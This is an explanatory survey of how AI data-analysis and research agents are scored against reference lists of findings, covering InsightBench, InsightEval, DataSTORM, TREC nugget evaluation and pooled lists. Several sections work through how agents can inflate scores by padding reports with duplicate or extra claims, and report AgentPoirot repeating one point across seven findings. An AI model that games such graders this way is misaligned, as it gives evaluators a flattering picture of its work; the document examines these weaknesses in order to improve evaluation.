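Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. With only eight tasks, the 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37).

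## Data-analysis findings scored against annotated lists

By planting patterns in a table, researchers can know in advance some of what a good analysis should find, which isn't possible for a research proposal. Sahu and colleagues built InsightBench this way. They copied the layout of tables in ServiceNow, a business software platform, and filled each of the 100 tables with 500 invented records. Expert annotators then wrote a goal for each table and worked through an analysis of it. The 475 findings in these analyses serve as the reference lists.

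### How InsightBench scores an agent

Sahu and colleagues built their own agent, AgentPoirot, which receives a table's structure and a goal. It generates three broad questions about the table and four follow-ups to each, and writes code to answer them, producing 15 findings. A single model, LLaMA-3-70b, then rates how closely a finding matches a listed entry on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers convert this rating to a score of at most 1.

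The matcher compares every entry with every finding. For each entry, only the best match counts, and the agent's score is the average of these best matches:

score = average over all entries of max S(entry, finding)

Here S is the match score, and the maximum runs over all of the agent's findings.

InsightBench grades by reference matching. LLaMA-3 scores how closely a finding resembles one that the annotators wrote down, not whether it is true or interesting. A biased matcher can still distort the result, for example by giving too much credit to long findings, but its scores are more constrained than those of a judge that grades a whole report without a list.

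The larger problem is that the scoring does not penalize false findings. Each entry's score depends only on its best-matching claim, so an added claim can raise the score but never lower it.

An agent can raise its score by making extra claims, because the matcher makes mistakes and each entry's score is the highest that any finding gets for it. Suppose the matcher wrongly gives an irrelevant finding 0.7 one time in 20. If an agent makes 15 irrelevant findings and these mistakes are independent, there is a 54% chance that a given entry scores at least 0.7 by mistake.

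Sahu and colleagues ran one test for false findings. They varied the slope of the trend from −0.1 to 0.9 in the table where resolution times grow steadily. When the slope was negative, no agent's findings scored above 0.5 against the entry about rising times, so the agents had not invented the trend. But the test covers only one false claim about one table, and it does not count toward the benchmark's score.

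InsightBench also compared LLaMA-3 with GPT-4o as the matcher on the first ten tables. GPT-4o gave scores 0.03 to 0.05 lower, but both models ranked the versions of AgentPoirot in nearly the same order. An advantage of LLaMA-3 is that its weights are public, so the benchmark can keep using the same version and its scores won't change because of a model update.

In a method that used less computation than comparing every pair, the matcher received both lists and chose the most suitable finding for each entry before scoring. Scores fell by 0.14 to 0.16, partly because the matcher often chose badly. For the entry about rising resolution times, it picked a finding about average times for each priority level, although another finding gave the rise month by month.

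The score also depends heavily on the goal the agent is given. AgentPoirot running on GPT-4o scored 0.60 with the annotators' goals and 0.40 when told only to look for interesting trends. Worse analysis may explain some of the drop, but an agent with a vaguer goal will also find true things that the annotators had no reason to list.

### Faults in the original list

Zhu and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 InsightBench cases before building InsightEval. Some had no goal or no table. Several questions referred to columns that didn't exist, and some goals were so broad that they barely limited what an analyst might report. The list for one table of hardware incidents had two entries for the same finding, that the problems were mostly with printers, so finding or missing it counts twice in an agent's score.

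Zhu and colleagues may be mistaken in one of their objections. According to an InsightBench entry, there is too little data to identify trends in resource allocation for "Cost Reduction" goals. They call this irrational because "Cost Reduction" is one of the categories in the table. But the fields Sahu and colleagues describe for goal tables, such as dates, owners, priorities and percentage completed, don't record resources, so the entry could well be right.

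Zhu and colleagues criticize the scoring for relying on a single model, ignoring false findings and giving no credit for true findings outside the list. The last two problems follow directly from the formula. Relying on a single model is a reasonable worry, but they did not measure LLaMA-3's bias, and Sahu and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o suggests that it had little effect on the ranking of the agents in that comparison.

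### A rebuilt list of 1,000 findings

InsightEval keeps the 100 cases and gives each one ten entries. A language model, o3-mini, rewrote the goals and added new questions. The questions cover six types, including two new ones: evaluative questions about data quality and exploratory questions about unexpected patterns. A model then wrote code to answer each question and turned the result into a finding. People checked the output at each stage and removed findings they considered wrong or misleading.

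In a final quality check, human experts approved 93.5% of the material for correctness and 92% for rationality (whether a finding is logical and serves the goal). If the 92% is a share of entries, about 80 of the 1,000 failed on rationality. Although o3-mini had helped write the list, it gave slightly lower marks (90.5% and 89%).

Two of the lists that Zhu and colleagues print as examples have serious faults. One is for a table of 500 incidents, where the goal is to find out whether any caller is reporting more incidents over time. In the first entry, David Loo raised far more incidents than other callers, but in the ninth, every caller, including Loo, raised 125. These entries contradict each other, so an agent can match both only by contradicting itself.

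The other list concerns managers in an IT department. In five of its ten entries, the finding is that Ed Gompf manages many more people than Mariano Maury, usually with the figures 76 and 25. A single finding could therefore match half the list. One of the five also contains an arithmetic error, giving 76 as 304% more than 25 when it is 204% more.

Zhu and colleagues removed duplicates and then measured how repetitive the remaining entries were. By one measure of shared vocabulary, average similarity between entries fell from 0.156 in InsightBench to 0.053 in InsightEval. But such measures count words, so, like ROUGE, they can score two sentences as dissimilar even when both make the same point.

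### Recall, precision, F1 and novelty

InsightEval keeps the InsightBench formula and calls the result recall:

recall = average over all entries of max S(entry, finding)

Precision reverses the direction. For each finding, it takes the best match among the entries:

precision = average over all findings of max S(finding, entry)

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Both are averages of graded scores here, so a precision of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the findings are correct or that every finding moderately resembles some entry in the reference list.

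The novelty score does need a yes or no. A finding counts as correct if its best match scores more than 5 out of 10. Three language models then consider each of the others, and at least two must accept a finding for it to count as a possible new discovery:

novelty = (M + C) / (M + N)

M is the number of findings that match the list, N is the number that don't, and C is the number of unmatched findings that the models accept. Leaving out C gives what the paper calls the original novelty score.

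The name "novelty score" is misleading because M also counts toward it. An agent that only repeats the annotators' list scores 100%. The formula estimates the share of findings that are acceptable, whether or not they are on the list. The share that are new discoveries is only C / (M + N).

### A worked example

Take the incident table from the first section, with these four entries on its list:

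1. Printers account for most hardware incidents.
2. Hardware is the most common category.
3. Time to resolution increases over time.
4. One technician handles far more incidents than any colleague.

An agent makes five findings, and the matcher gives them these best scores:

| Finding | True? | Closest entry | Best match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most hardware incidents involve printers | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |
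| Printer trouble dominates the hardware category | Yes, but a duplicate | 1 | 0.8 |
| More incidents concern hardware than anything else | Yes | 2 | 0.7 |
| Time to resolution decreases over time | No | 3 | 0.4 |
| Few incidents arrive at weekends | Yes, but not listed | None | 0.1 |

For recall, each entry keeps its best score. The first entry gets 0.9 and ignores the duplicate. The second gets 0.7, and the third gets 0.4 from a claim that says the opposite. Nothing resembles the fourth, so it gets 0.1:

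recall = (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.525

precision = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.58

F1 = 2 × 0.525 × 0.58 / (0.525 + 0.58) = 0.55

The false finding scores four times as high as the true one about weekends because it shares a subject and most of its words with an entry. A careful matcher might score a reversed claim below 0.4, but InsightBench prompts the matcher to rate only how close two statements are, and a sentence with one wrong word is close in some sense.

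The duplicate raises precision. Without it, precision would be 2.1 / 4, or 0.525, and F1 would also fall to 0.525. If the agent repeated the printer finding ten more times at 0.9 each, its F1 would rise to 0.63 even though it had found nothing new.

Now suppose the agent checks its work before submitting and deletes the false finding. Precision rises to 0.625, but the third entry loses its best match. If the next best match scores 0.1, recall drops to 0.45 and F1 falls from 0.55 to 0.52, so removing an error lowers the agent's score. If the agent instead deletes the true finding about weekends, and some other finding also scores 0.1 on the fourth entry, precision rises to 0.70 and F1 to 0.60.

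Adding precision to the score doesn't guarantee that false findings will lower it. They lower it if they resemble nothing on the annotated list, but so do true findings that the annotators left out.

The novelty score handles this case better if the models vote correctly. Three of the five findings score above the threshold, so the original score is 60%. If the models accept the weekend finding and reject the reversed trend, the novelty score is 80%, the true share of correct findings, though it still counts the duplicate as a separate success. If the models also accept the reversed trend, the novelty score is 100%.

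Zhu and colleagues limited padding in their experiments by requiring 12 findings from every agent. An agent can't add extra findings under that rule, but it can still fill the 12 places with safe variations on one point. AgentPoirot did much the same in the printed example about the IT department, where it reported in seven of its 12 findings that Gompf manages far more people than Maury or that Gompf manages about three-quarters of the staff.

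Zhu and colleagues counted nine of the 12 findings as matching the list. One of the other three was that 1.94% of the IT employees have no manager. The agent's other figures support this, because 76 of the 103 employees report to Gompf and 25 to Maury, which leaves two, or 1.94%. The finding is therefore probably true, and arguably more useful than a seventh statement of Gompf's workload, but it lowers precision while the repeated statements raise it.

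### Results and the comparison with experts

Zhu and colleagues tested ten systems. Three were plain language models that received a written description of each table, and their F1 scores were between 0.33 and 0.35. The seven agents did better:

| Agent | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, with GPT-4o | 0.398 | 0.407 | 0.402 |
| CodeGen, with GPT-4o | 0.429 | 0.441 | 0.435 |
| Pandas Agent, with GPT-4o | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.505 |
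| DeepResearchAgent, with GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.520 | 0.511 |
| AgentPoirot, with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.521 |
| AgentPoirot, with GPT-4o | 0.529 | 0.549 | 0.539 |
| AgentPoirot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.552 | 0.626 | 0.587 |

Ranking the ten systems by F1, which takes precision into account, instead of by recall changes the order of only one pair. AgentPoirot with DeepSeek-V3 moves above DeepResearchAgent, and the top agent stays the same.

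Every system had higher precision than recall. Zhu and colleagues think this is because agents report and repeat what they are confident about, without exploring the table widely. The IT department example fits this explanation, which also means that high precision here partly reflects repetition.

Ten human experts scored a sample of 30 cases to test whether F1 was a better measure than recall. For every agent, F1 was higher than recall and closer to the experts' score. The paper concludes that F1 better reflects an agent's ability.

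This is weak evidence. F1 always lies between recall and precision, and precision was higher than recall for every system, so F1 had to be higher than recall. Since the experts' scores were also higher than recall, F1 was almost certain to be closer to them. Any change that raised the scores would have had the same effect. For example, if the experts gave an agent 0.70 and its recall, F1 and precision were 0.55, 0.59 and 0.63, F1 would be closer than recall to the experts' score, but precision alone would be closer still, and so would recall plus 0.1.

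The difference is also small. For five of the seven agents, F1 is at most one percentage point above recall, and the largest gap is 3.5 points. With 30 cases, a different sample could easily shift the experts' average for an agent by more than that.

A better test would compare the pattern of scores instead of their level. A good metric should score an agent higher on a table where the experts thought it did well than on one where they thought it did badly. Testing agents that make many false claims would be especially useful, because recall can't penalise those claims and F1 sometimes can. These results barely test the case precision is meant for, because there are only 12 findings per agent and precision is close to recall throughout.

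### The bias that remains

InsightEval's matcher averages the scores of two models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging halves any bias that only one model has, but doesn't reduce a bias they share. For example, if only GPT-3.5-Turbo scored long findings 0.2 too high, the average for those findings would be 0.1 too high.

Averaging can also let a weak model's score outweigh a strong model's. Suppose Gemini gives the reversed trend 0.3 because it is false, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, gives it 0.9 based only on the shared words. The average, 0.6, is above the threshold, so the false finding counts as correct and is never sent to the three novelty models.

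Favouritism by the matchers towards their own model families probably doesn't explain why the best agent won, because OpenAI and Google made the two matchers and the agent used a model from Anthropic.

The way the list was written is a more likely source of bias. The prompt that Zhu and colleagues used to write new questions repeats several instructions almost word for word from AgentPoirot's own prompt. Both methods also involve writing code to answer each question and turning the answer into a one-sentence finding. An agent that asks the same kinds of questions as the list's writers will match more entries, whichever matcher is used, and AgentPoirot took the top three places. It may be the best agent, since it also beat Pandas Agent on the original InsightBench list, but the size of its lead on InsightEval is hard to interpret.

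The novelty vote has a different weakness. Zhu and colleagues give the three models the goal, the table's schema and the earlier findings, and have them reason before they answer. A schema contains column names, data types and a few summary values, which are enough to judge whether a claim is plausible but usually not whether it is true. A model could reject a finding about a column that doesn't exist, but it couldn't check whether resolution times rose or fell. Using three models instead of one doesn't help much, because all three lack the same information.

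The vote appears to be strict. For AgentPoirot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an average of 73.4% of findings across eight business categories matched the list, and adding the findings that the models accepted raised this to 77.5%. The models therefore accepted only about 15% of the unmatched findings, and none in two of the categories. Perhaps the rest were mostly false, or the models rejected true claims they could not check. Running code on the table would settle many of these cases.

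Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is representative rather than exhaustive. The next section covers other projects that have tried to complete their lists by adding true findings after graders discover them.

### Two matchers on the same benchmark

In *DataSTORM*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used InsightBench to test a new agent for exploring databases. They first tried LLaMA-3 as the matcher, as Sahu and colleagues had, and found that it almost always gave a rating of 7 out of 10, even when the two findings clearly had nothing in common. The model was apparently copying the 7 from a sample response included in the prompt to show the format.

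This can't be how LLaMA-3 behaved in the original study. If every comparison had scored 7, every agent would have averaged about 0.7, but Sahu and colleagues reported averages between 0.35 and 0.60. The two teams may have used different versions or settings. A fixed prompt and a named model were not enough to reproduce the matcher's behavior. Anyone who reuses a matcher should first test it on a few pairs that obviously don't match.

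Liu and colleagues replaced LLaMA-3 with two other matchers and reported both sets of scores. Both agents ran on GPT-5:

| Agent | GPT-4o as matcher | Qwen3-30B as matcher |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoirot | 47.1% | 49.9% |
| DataSTORM | 61.9% | 69.3% |
| Difference (points) | 14.8 | 19.4 |

DataSTORM won under both matchers, so the ranking doesn't depend on which of them is right. The size of its lead does. Qwen3-30B was more generous than GPT-4o to both agents, but by 2.8 points for AgentPoirot and 7.4 for DataSTORM. Subtracting a constant from Qwen's scores would therefore not make them agree with GPT-4o's. It might have been more willing to credit near misses, or it might have liked something about DataSTORM's style. Averaging the matchers, as InsightEval does, would have given a lead of 17.1 points and hidden the disagreement. (The paper's abstract calls the 19.4 points a relative improvement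 of 19.4%, but the relative improvement is 39%.)

These scores measure only recall, so they don't penalize false findings or a larger number of findings. DataSTORM could explore up to 22 questions per table in this test. If it submitted more findings than AgentPoirot, some of its lead may come from having more chances to match the annotated list.

Liu and colleagues also examined failed matches, which few studies do. They randomly chose 20 entries on the InsightBench list whose best match score was 0.5 and looked for the cause. In nine of the 20 cases (45%), the entry itself was faulty. One was about printers, which didn't appear in the data, and another had no evidence for its claim that cities such as Tokyo and London had high retention. In the other 11 cases, the agent had missed something, and five of those involved trends over time.

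With only 20 cases, the 95% interval for the share of faulty entries runs from about 26% to 66%. The researchers also had some reason to blame the list, since they were explaining their own agent's failures. But the result agrees with what Zhu and colleagues had found in the same benchmark. If a third of all entries failed to match and 45% of those were faulty, an agent that reports only what the data supports could not match about 15% of the list.

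The sample can't show how many faulty entries the agent did match, because if an agent makes the same mistake as the annotators, the benchmark records a success and nobody reviews the match.

### Later benchmarks and precision

InsightEval appeared in November 2025. Three 2026 studies scored agents against InsightBench-style lists of findings, and none used precision. *DataSTORM* is one of these studies, although Liu and colleagues cite InsightEval for the errors it found in the list.

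*CIPHER* (Heuillet and Peddiraju, 2026), a study of data-science agents from Amazon Web Services, scored agents on InsightBench by the share of listed findings they retrieved, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the matcher. This share is easier to understand than an average of similarity scores, but it still measures only recall. Heuillet and Peddiraju count 428 entries on the list, whereas Sahu and colleagues counted 475.

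Together, these studies give five scores for AgentPoirot on InsightBench:

| Study | Model that AgentPoirot used | Matcher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3-70b | 60% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 47.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Qwen3-30B | 49.9% |
| Heuillet and Peddiraju | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1% |
| Heuillet and Peddiraju | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.8% |

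The agent scored 10 to 13 points lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 is a much stronger model. This is probably because the later matchers were stricter, not because the analysis got worse. Comparing scores from different studies would therefore be a mistake, even when the benchmark has the same name.

The third study, *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026), built a new benchmark from six government datasets that had official reports. Its reference list was 56 findings taken from those reports. It kept the InsightBench formula and used GPT-4o as the matcher. No agent scored above 0.34.

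They also tested the matcher against people, in a way that avoids the problem with InsightEval's comparison. For each of 50 pairs of findings, three annotators judged which finding was closer to a listed entry, and by how much. These preferences had a correlation of 0.67 with the differences between the matcher's scores. Scoring every finding higher would not raise this correlation. The correlation is good enough for comparing averages over many findings, but it leaves more than half of the variation in human preferences unexplained, so a single match score is not very reliable.

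To see what the matches had in common, Hasegawa and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate 280 pairs of listed and generated findings from 1 to 5 on how closely they matched in topic, main argument, specific names and specific numbers. Most pairs scored fairly well on topic, but none reached 3 on numbers.

Even so, findings with the wrong numbers can get high match scores. According to one entry, 13 of 36 health regions in Ontario had elevated levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in more than 10% of homes. An agent reported 49 very high measurements in Ontario and a high proportion of elevated readings in Manitoba. It made the same general point, that provinces with low averages can have local problems, but gave none of the entry's figures. Its finding scored 0.64, which would count as correct under InsightEval's threshold. That score may be fair for a reader who wants the general picture, but it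 is far too high if the purpose is to check whether an agent calculates correctly.

*DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents in companies, measures recall rather than precision because deciding whether an unlisted finding is useful is subjective and hard to automate. Instead, it uses a second list of facts that are irrelevant to the question, called distractors. An agent's distractor avoidance is 1 minus the share of distractors that appear in its report. Findings on neither list don't lower this score, whether they are true or invented, so the benchmark also needs a separate measure of factuality.

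Scoring precision is riskier when questions are vague. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026), a survey of research on extracting findings from tables, examined the questions and goals that benchmarks give to agents. In all but two benchmarks, most of these could be read in more than one way, while the answer key usually allowed only one reading. An agent that chooses another sensible reading loses recall because it misses the listed findings, and if precision is also scored, it loses precision because the findings it reports instead are not on the list.

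Some benchmarks leave less to the matcher's judgment by using questions instead of similarity scores. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), a model checks whether an agent's findings contain enough information to answer each question on a checklist. For one of the three datasets, the model has to answer the questions from the findings alone, and a program compares its answers with the correct ones. A finding that gets a trend backwards should then produce a wrong answer, whereas a similarity score might have given it partial credit. But the checklist still measures coverage, so false claims unrelated to its questions don't affect the score.

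False claims can also be counted without a list. In a separate test on a database of armed conflicts, Liu and colleagues took 50 numerical claims from DataSTORM's reports. An author checked each claim against the database query behind it and the table the query returned. The number was faithful to the table in 86% of cases and wrong in 10%, and the author was unsure about the rest. None of the queries was clearly wrong. The interval for the error rate is wide, about 4% to 21%, and the check doesn't measure what the reports left out. But it accepts a true claim even if no annotator had thought of it, so it measures the accuracy that precision in InsightEval only approximates.

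## Incomplete reference lists for public meetings and agent logs

Real meetings have no planted patterns, so a person has to read the transcript and decide what belongs on the reference list. Martin and Venugopal (2026) used such a list to check a model's work in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*. They transcribed more than 25,000 city council meetings in California and had Gemini 3 Flash list the issues that came before each council. A research assistant then read the transcripts of seven meetings, about 360 pages, and listed the issues following the same written instructions.

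The assistant listed 133 issues, the model listed 131, and 102 matched, giving a recall of 76.7% and a precision of 77.9%. Many of the mismatches had causes other than the model missing issues or making them up.

### What counts as one issue

Most of the apparent inventions came from the Santa Barbara meeting, which was supplied as four video files. The model listed 18 issues there that the assistant had not. Martin and Venugopal found all 18 in the other files from the same day, so the assistant's list apparently didn't cover all the material the model had seen. Leaving out Santa Barbara raises precision to 89.1% (90 of 101) and barely changes recall (76.3%).

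Recall stayed low mainly because the two lists divided the meetings differently. In the other six meetings, 28 issues appeared only on the assistant's list. Half of them came from Compton, where the assistant made a separate entry for each resident who spoke, including one who asked for a job with the city and one who wanted help finding a missing daughter. The model grouped such comments into broader topics. Of the 28 issues, 18 were not on the published agenda, and most of those were also cases where the assistant divided topics more finely than the model. If all 18 were removed from the list, recall would be 90%.

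Martin and Venugopal consider both ways of dividing a meeting acceptable. The model's way fits the instructions slightly better, because they were limited to issues that council members commented or voted on, and the members may not have responded to a resident's request for a job.

The matching rule makes such differences expensive. A program compared the stretch of the recording that each entry covered and, with less weight, the wording of the titles. For the recording it calculated

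overlap = time the two entries share / time from the earlier start to the later end

and it could accept a pair if the overlap was at least 0.3 or the titles were similar enough. Suppose ten residents speak for three minutes each. The assistant makes ten entries, and the model makes one that covers the whole half hour. Each of the assistant's entries has an overlap of 3/30, or 0.1, with the model's, so none matches unless the titles happen to be alike. Recall is then 0 of 10 and precision is 0 of 1, although both lists cover the same speeches.

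Content also has no effect on the match when the times agree, so two entries for the same ten minutes can match even if one wrongly records that the council rejected a project. Martin and Venugopal therefore compared the vote counts separately and found that 48 of 50 agreed. In one of the two exceptions, the council had voted four to three, but the assistant had recorded the three opponents as abstaining. The official minutes confirmed the model's count. In the other, the assistant recorded four votes in favour and the model four against. Martin and Venugopal attributed this to ambiguity about the order of the columns, but the instructions had fixed the order, so it looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

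They explained the mismatched issues in detail but had less reason to question the 102 matches. Reviewing mismatches more closely than matches tends to raise the model's score.

### How often matchers are wrong

Findings without timestamps usually need a language model to match them to a reference list. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tested one on security flaws in computer code. Their tool, CREED, uses a language model to infer what a programmer assumed when writing a function and then look for ways that assumption could fail. They ran CREED and four rival tools on 50 functions, each with one flaw that developers had already documented and fixed. GPT-5.4 compared each finding with the documentation and the fix to judge whether it explained the same flaw.

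Two PhD students in security labelled 50 of the findings without seeing the matcher's verdicts. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the matcher on 48. In the other two cases, the matcher rejected a finding that did match.

The 96% agreement is weaker evidence of the matcher's accuracy than it seems, because most findings did not match the known flaw. The five tools made 912 findings and found the known flaw 122 times, so a random sample of 50 findings would probably include fewer than ten true matches. A matcher that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts on about 40 of the 50. Better evidence comes from the 11 functions on which CREED seemed to fail. Liu and Böhme checked each one and found that the matcher had misjudged CREED's report in two cases, so it had recognised 39 of CREED's 41 successes, or 95%. They also read every match it had accepted for all five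 tools and found only one that was wrong. Counting the two misjudged cases as successes would raise CREED's recall from the reported 78% to 82%.

Matching is harder when the reference is short. For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions about fire-safety law that people had sent to the South Korean government, along with the official answers. GPT-4o compared models' answers with the official ones and passed or failed each. Two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's own answers by hand and agreed with its verdicts on 88.3% of them. GPT-4o had wrongly failed another 10.8% and wrongly passed the other 0.9%.

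By these figures, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct answers and rejected 97% of the wrong ones. It gave its own answers a score of 62.1%, lower than the researchers' 72.0%, so it showed no sign of favouring its own work.

Most of the wrong rejections happened when the official answer was concise. GPT-4o treated that answer as complete and marked down responses that gave more specific details. Chae and colleagues also give nearly the opposite example, a correct answer that failed because it gave too little detail. The grading prompt may explain both, because it required an answer to be factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official one but included no instructions for handling correct details that the official answer lacked.

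Both matchers erred towards rejecting, while most of the code-feedback judges, who had no reference, erred towards accepting. A written reference probably gives a model grounds to reject anything that differs from it. But the reference can itself contain errors, as the clinicians' notes did, and matchers that rate similarity on a scale can still give too much credit to findings with the wrong numbers.

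### True findings that nobody listed

Liu and Böhme read the first finding that CREED gave for each of the 50 functions to see how often true findings counted as false alarms because the list omitted them. Of these findings, 23 described the known flaw and 14 described a different real flaw. Precision was therefore 46% according to the list, but 74% when all real flaws were counted.

Developers have patched 11 of those 14 flaws, so the higher figure doesn't depend only on Liu and Böhme's opinion of their own tool. But a report's first finding may be more reliable than its later ones, and Liu and Böhme did not inspect the rival tools' unmatched findings in the same way. Their comparison of the tools still counts every unlisted flaw as a false alarm. They also had to clean the list before using it, removing ten of the 60 functions they examined because those ten didn't contain the documented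 flaw, which left 50.

Researchers who evaluate search engines have dealt with unlisted facts for more than twenty years. Much of their work comes from the Text REtrieval Conferences (TREC), in which teams run their systems on the same questions and assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grade the results. In 2003, TREC began to grade answers to definition questions by "nuggets", which are facts that an assessor can mark as present or absent in an answer. The assessor lists the nuggets and labels each one "vital" or "okay", then reads every answer and checks off the nuggets it contains.

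Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, found that people agreed well enough about the basic facts to make recall meaningful. Precision was "more problematic". It requires a count of all the facts in an answer, and, as with the residents' comments in Compton, the count depends on how someone divides them. TREC used length as a substitute. Each nugget in an answer earned it an allowance of characters, and an answer that exceeded its total allowance lost precision:

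precision = allowance / length

An answer twice as long as its allowance has a precision of 50%, whether the extra text is false, true but missing from the reference list, or uninformative. Voorhees called this measure crude but found that it agreed well enough with people's opinions of the answers.

TREC combined the two figures in an F-score, and only the vital nuggets counted towards recall. One assessor's choice between "vital" and "okay" could therefore change a system's score considerably. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) proposed making this distinction less sharp by combining the opinions of several assessors.

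Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, had GPT-4o write the reference lists and match answers to them for TREC's 2024 track on answers written from retrieved documents. They compared its results with NIST assessors' on 56 questions and 45 sets of answers, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The overall rankings agreed well, with a tau of 0.89 when the assessors had edited a model's list and 0.73 when they had written their own. For single questions, tau averaged only 0.36 to 0.54, too low to show where a system had gone wrong.

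Much of that disagreement came from the list. When GPT-4o matched answers to the assessors' edited lists instead of its own, the average for single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. GPT-4o also matched more strictly than the assessors did. On the edited lists, it marked 27.2% of the nuggets as fully present, compared with the assessors' 35.6%, and it used "partly present" almost three times as often. Partial matches don't count toward the main score, so the stricter matching lowers recall.

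One of their examples shows how much the way facts are divided into nuggets can affect the result. An answer about African rulers' part in the slave trade fully matched two of five sample nuggets from the model's list and partly matched two more. It matched only one of five sample nuggets from the edited list. The edited list had separate nuggets for selling war captives, criminals and debtors, and the answer mentioned none of these groups.

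Pradeep and colleagues measured only recall, so a true claim outside the list did not affect a system's score. Other evaluations of long research reports check such claims separately. DRBench measures factuality, and InsightEval has three models vote on unmatched findings. One automatic grader for the reports in TREC 2025 keeps the nugget list for coverage but replaces precision with sentence support, which measures how well the cited sources back up the report's sentences. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of coverage and sentence support.

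Suppose a report has 20 sentences, its sources support 18 of them, and it covers six of the ten nuggets on the reference list. Coverage is 60%, support is 90%, and F1 is 72%. If the grader used ordinary precision instead of support, and only six sentences matched the list, precision would be 30% and F1 would be 40%. With support, a claim isn't counted as wrong just because it is missing from the list. But a system can raise its support score by adding trivial sentences with correct citations, and a sentence that repeats an error in its source still counts as supported.

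### Pooling what several systems find

Another way to fill gaps in a list is to collect candidates from many systems. TREC has done this with documents since the 1990s, because nobody can read half a million articles for every question. Organisers pool the top results from many search systems, and an assessor reads every document in the pool and marks it as relevant or not. Anything outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

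A new system can therefore lose credit for finding good documents that no earlier system found. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) tested this on a collection from 1999. Its assessors had judged a pool of 86,830 documents, drawn from the top 100 results of 71 runs (a run is one system's results for all 50 questions). The researchers made a new pool from five modern runs and 52 old ones that the original pool had left out. Assessors read the 3,842 documents that nobody had judged before and found 158 (about 4%) relevant. Adding these hardly changed the ranking of the 134 runs (tau above 0.99).

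Smaller or less varied pools are riskier. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) describes a test on four datasets in which the researchers removed the documents that only one family of search models had found and counted them as irrelevant. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order, 18 of them on two of the datasets. All 19 errors disappeared when a language model judged each new system's documents as that system joined the comparison.

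Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, used pooling to grade reports about AI agents' logs. The researchers were testing their own system, a Scale AI system also called Insights Generator. Some of its agents propose patterns from a sample of logs, and others test each pattern on the whole set. One of its findings was that in 84% of the failed runs that used Python, the code ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing.

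They compared it with four other systems on three sets of logs, from spreadsheet tasks, difficult exam questions and long office tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 read the findings of all the systems and grouped those that described the same pattern. The groups became the reference list, with 50 entries each for the spreadsheet and exam logs and 35 for the office logs. A report's coverage is the share of entries for which it cites at least one of the entry's logs.

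Manglik and colleagues say that coverage is not an independent measure, because the list consists of the compared systems' own findings, and they leave it out of their main results. If all five systems overlook a pattern, it never reaches the list and no system loses credit. A pattern that one system invented can also become an entry, which gives that system credit and makes the others appear to have missed something. TREC's assessors would have removed such an entry, but Claude was instructed only to group the findings, not to check them.

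High coverage was also too easy to achieve. Insights Generator contributed findings to only 12 of the 50 entries for the spreadsheet logs, yet its coverage was 87%. Most of that credit must have come from citing the same logs in support of other findings. Four of the five systems scored at least 87% on every set of logs, so the measure barely separates them. The length of the list also depended on which model grouped the findings. GPT-5.4 sorted the findings about the office logs into 27 entries, while Claude had made 35.

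### Comparing reports without a list

Manglik and colleagues also compared the reports in ways that need no reference list. The strongest rival overall was CC Subagents, a version of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that gives parts of the work to helper agents.

| Measure | Insights Generator | CC Subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the pooled list, spreadsheet logs | 87% | 93% |
| Pairwise wins, spreadsheet and exam logs | 76.0% | 60.7% |
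| Experts' ratings of single findings, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.22 |
| Spreadsheet agent's score after engineers used the report (27.0% before) | 57.4% | 43.2% |
| Office agent's score after engineers used the report (19.4% before) | 20.5% | 18.4% |

For the pairwise wins, Claude Opus 4.6 read two whole reports in both orders and chose the one that would be more useful to an engineer. Each percentage is a system's win rate against all the other systems in the comparison. Every system in the main comparison also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The result was similar, with win rates of 79.9% and 64.3%.

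A separate test suggests that these judges gave reports too much credit for having more findings. Manglik and colleagues had a model check the findings in four of Insights Generator's reports against the cited logs, and removed the seven it rated as unsupported. The judges preferred the original report in 13 of 16 comparisons, even though they were instructed to penalise unsupported claims. The model read at most three logs per finding, so some of the seven may have been true. Even so, the judges would probably have rated an agent lower for deleting its doubtful claims.

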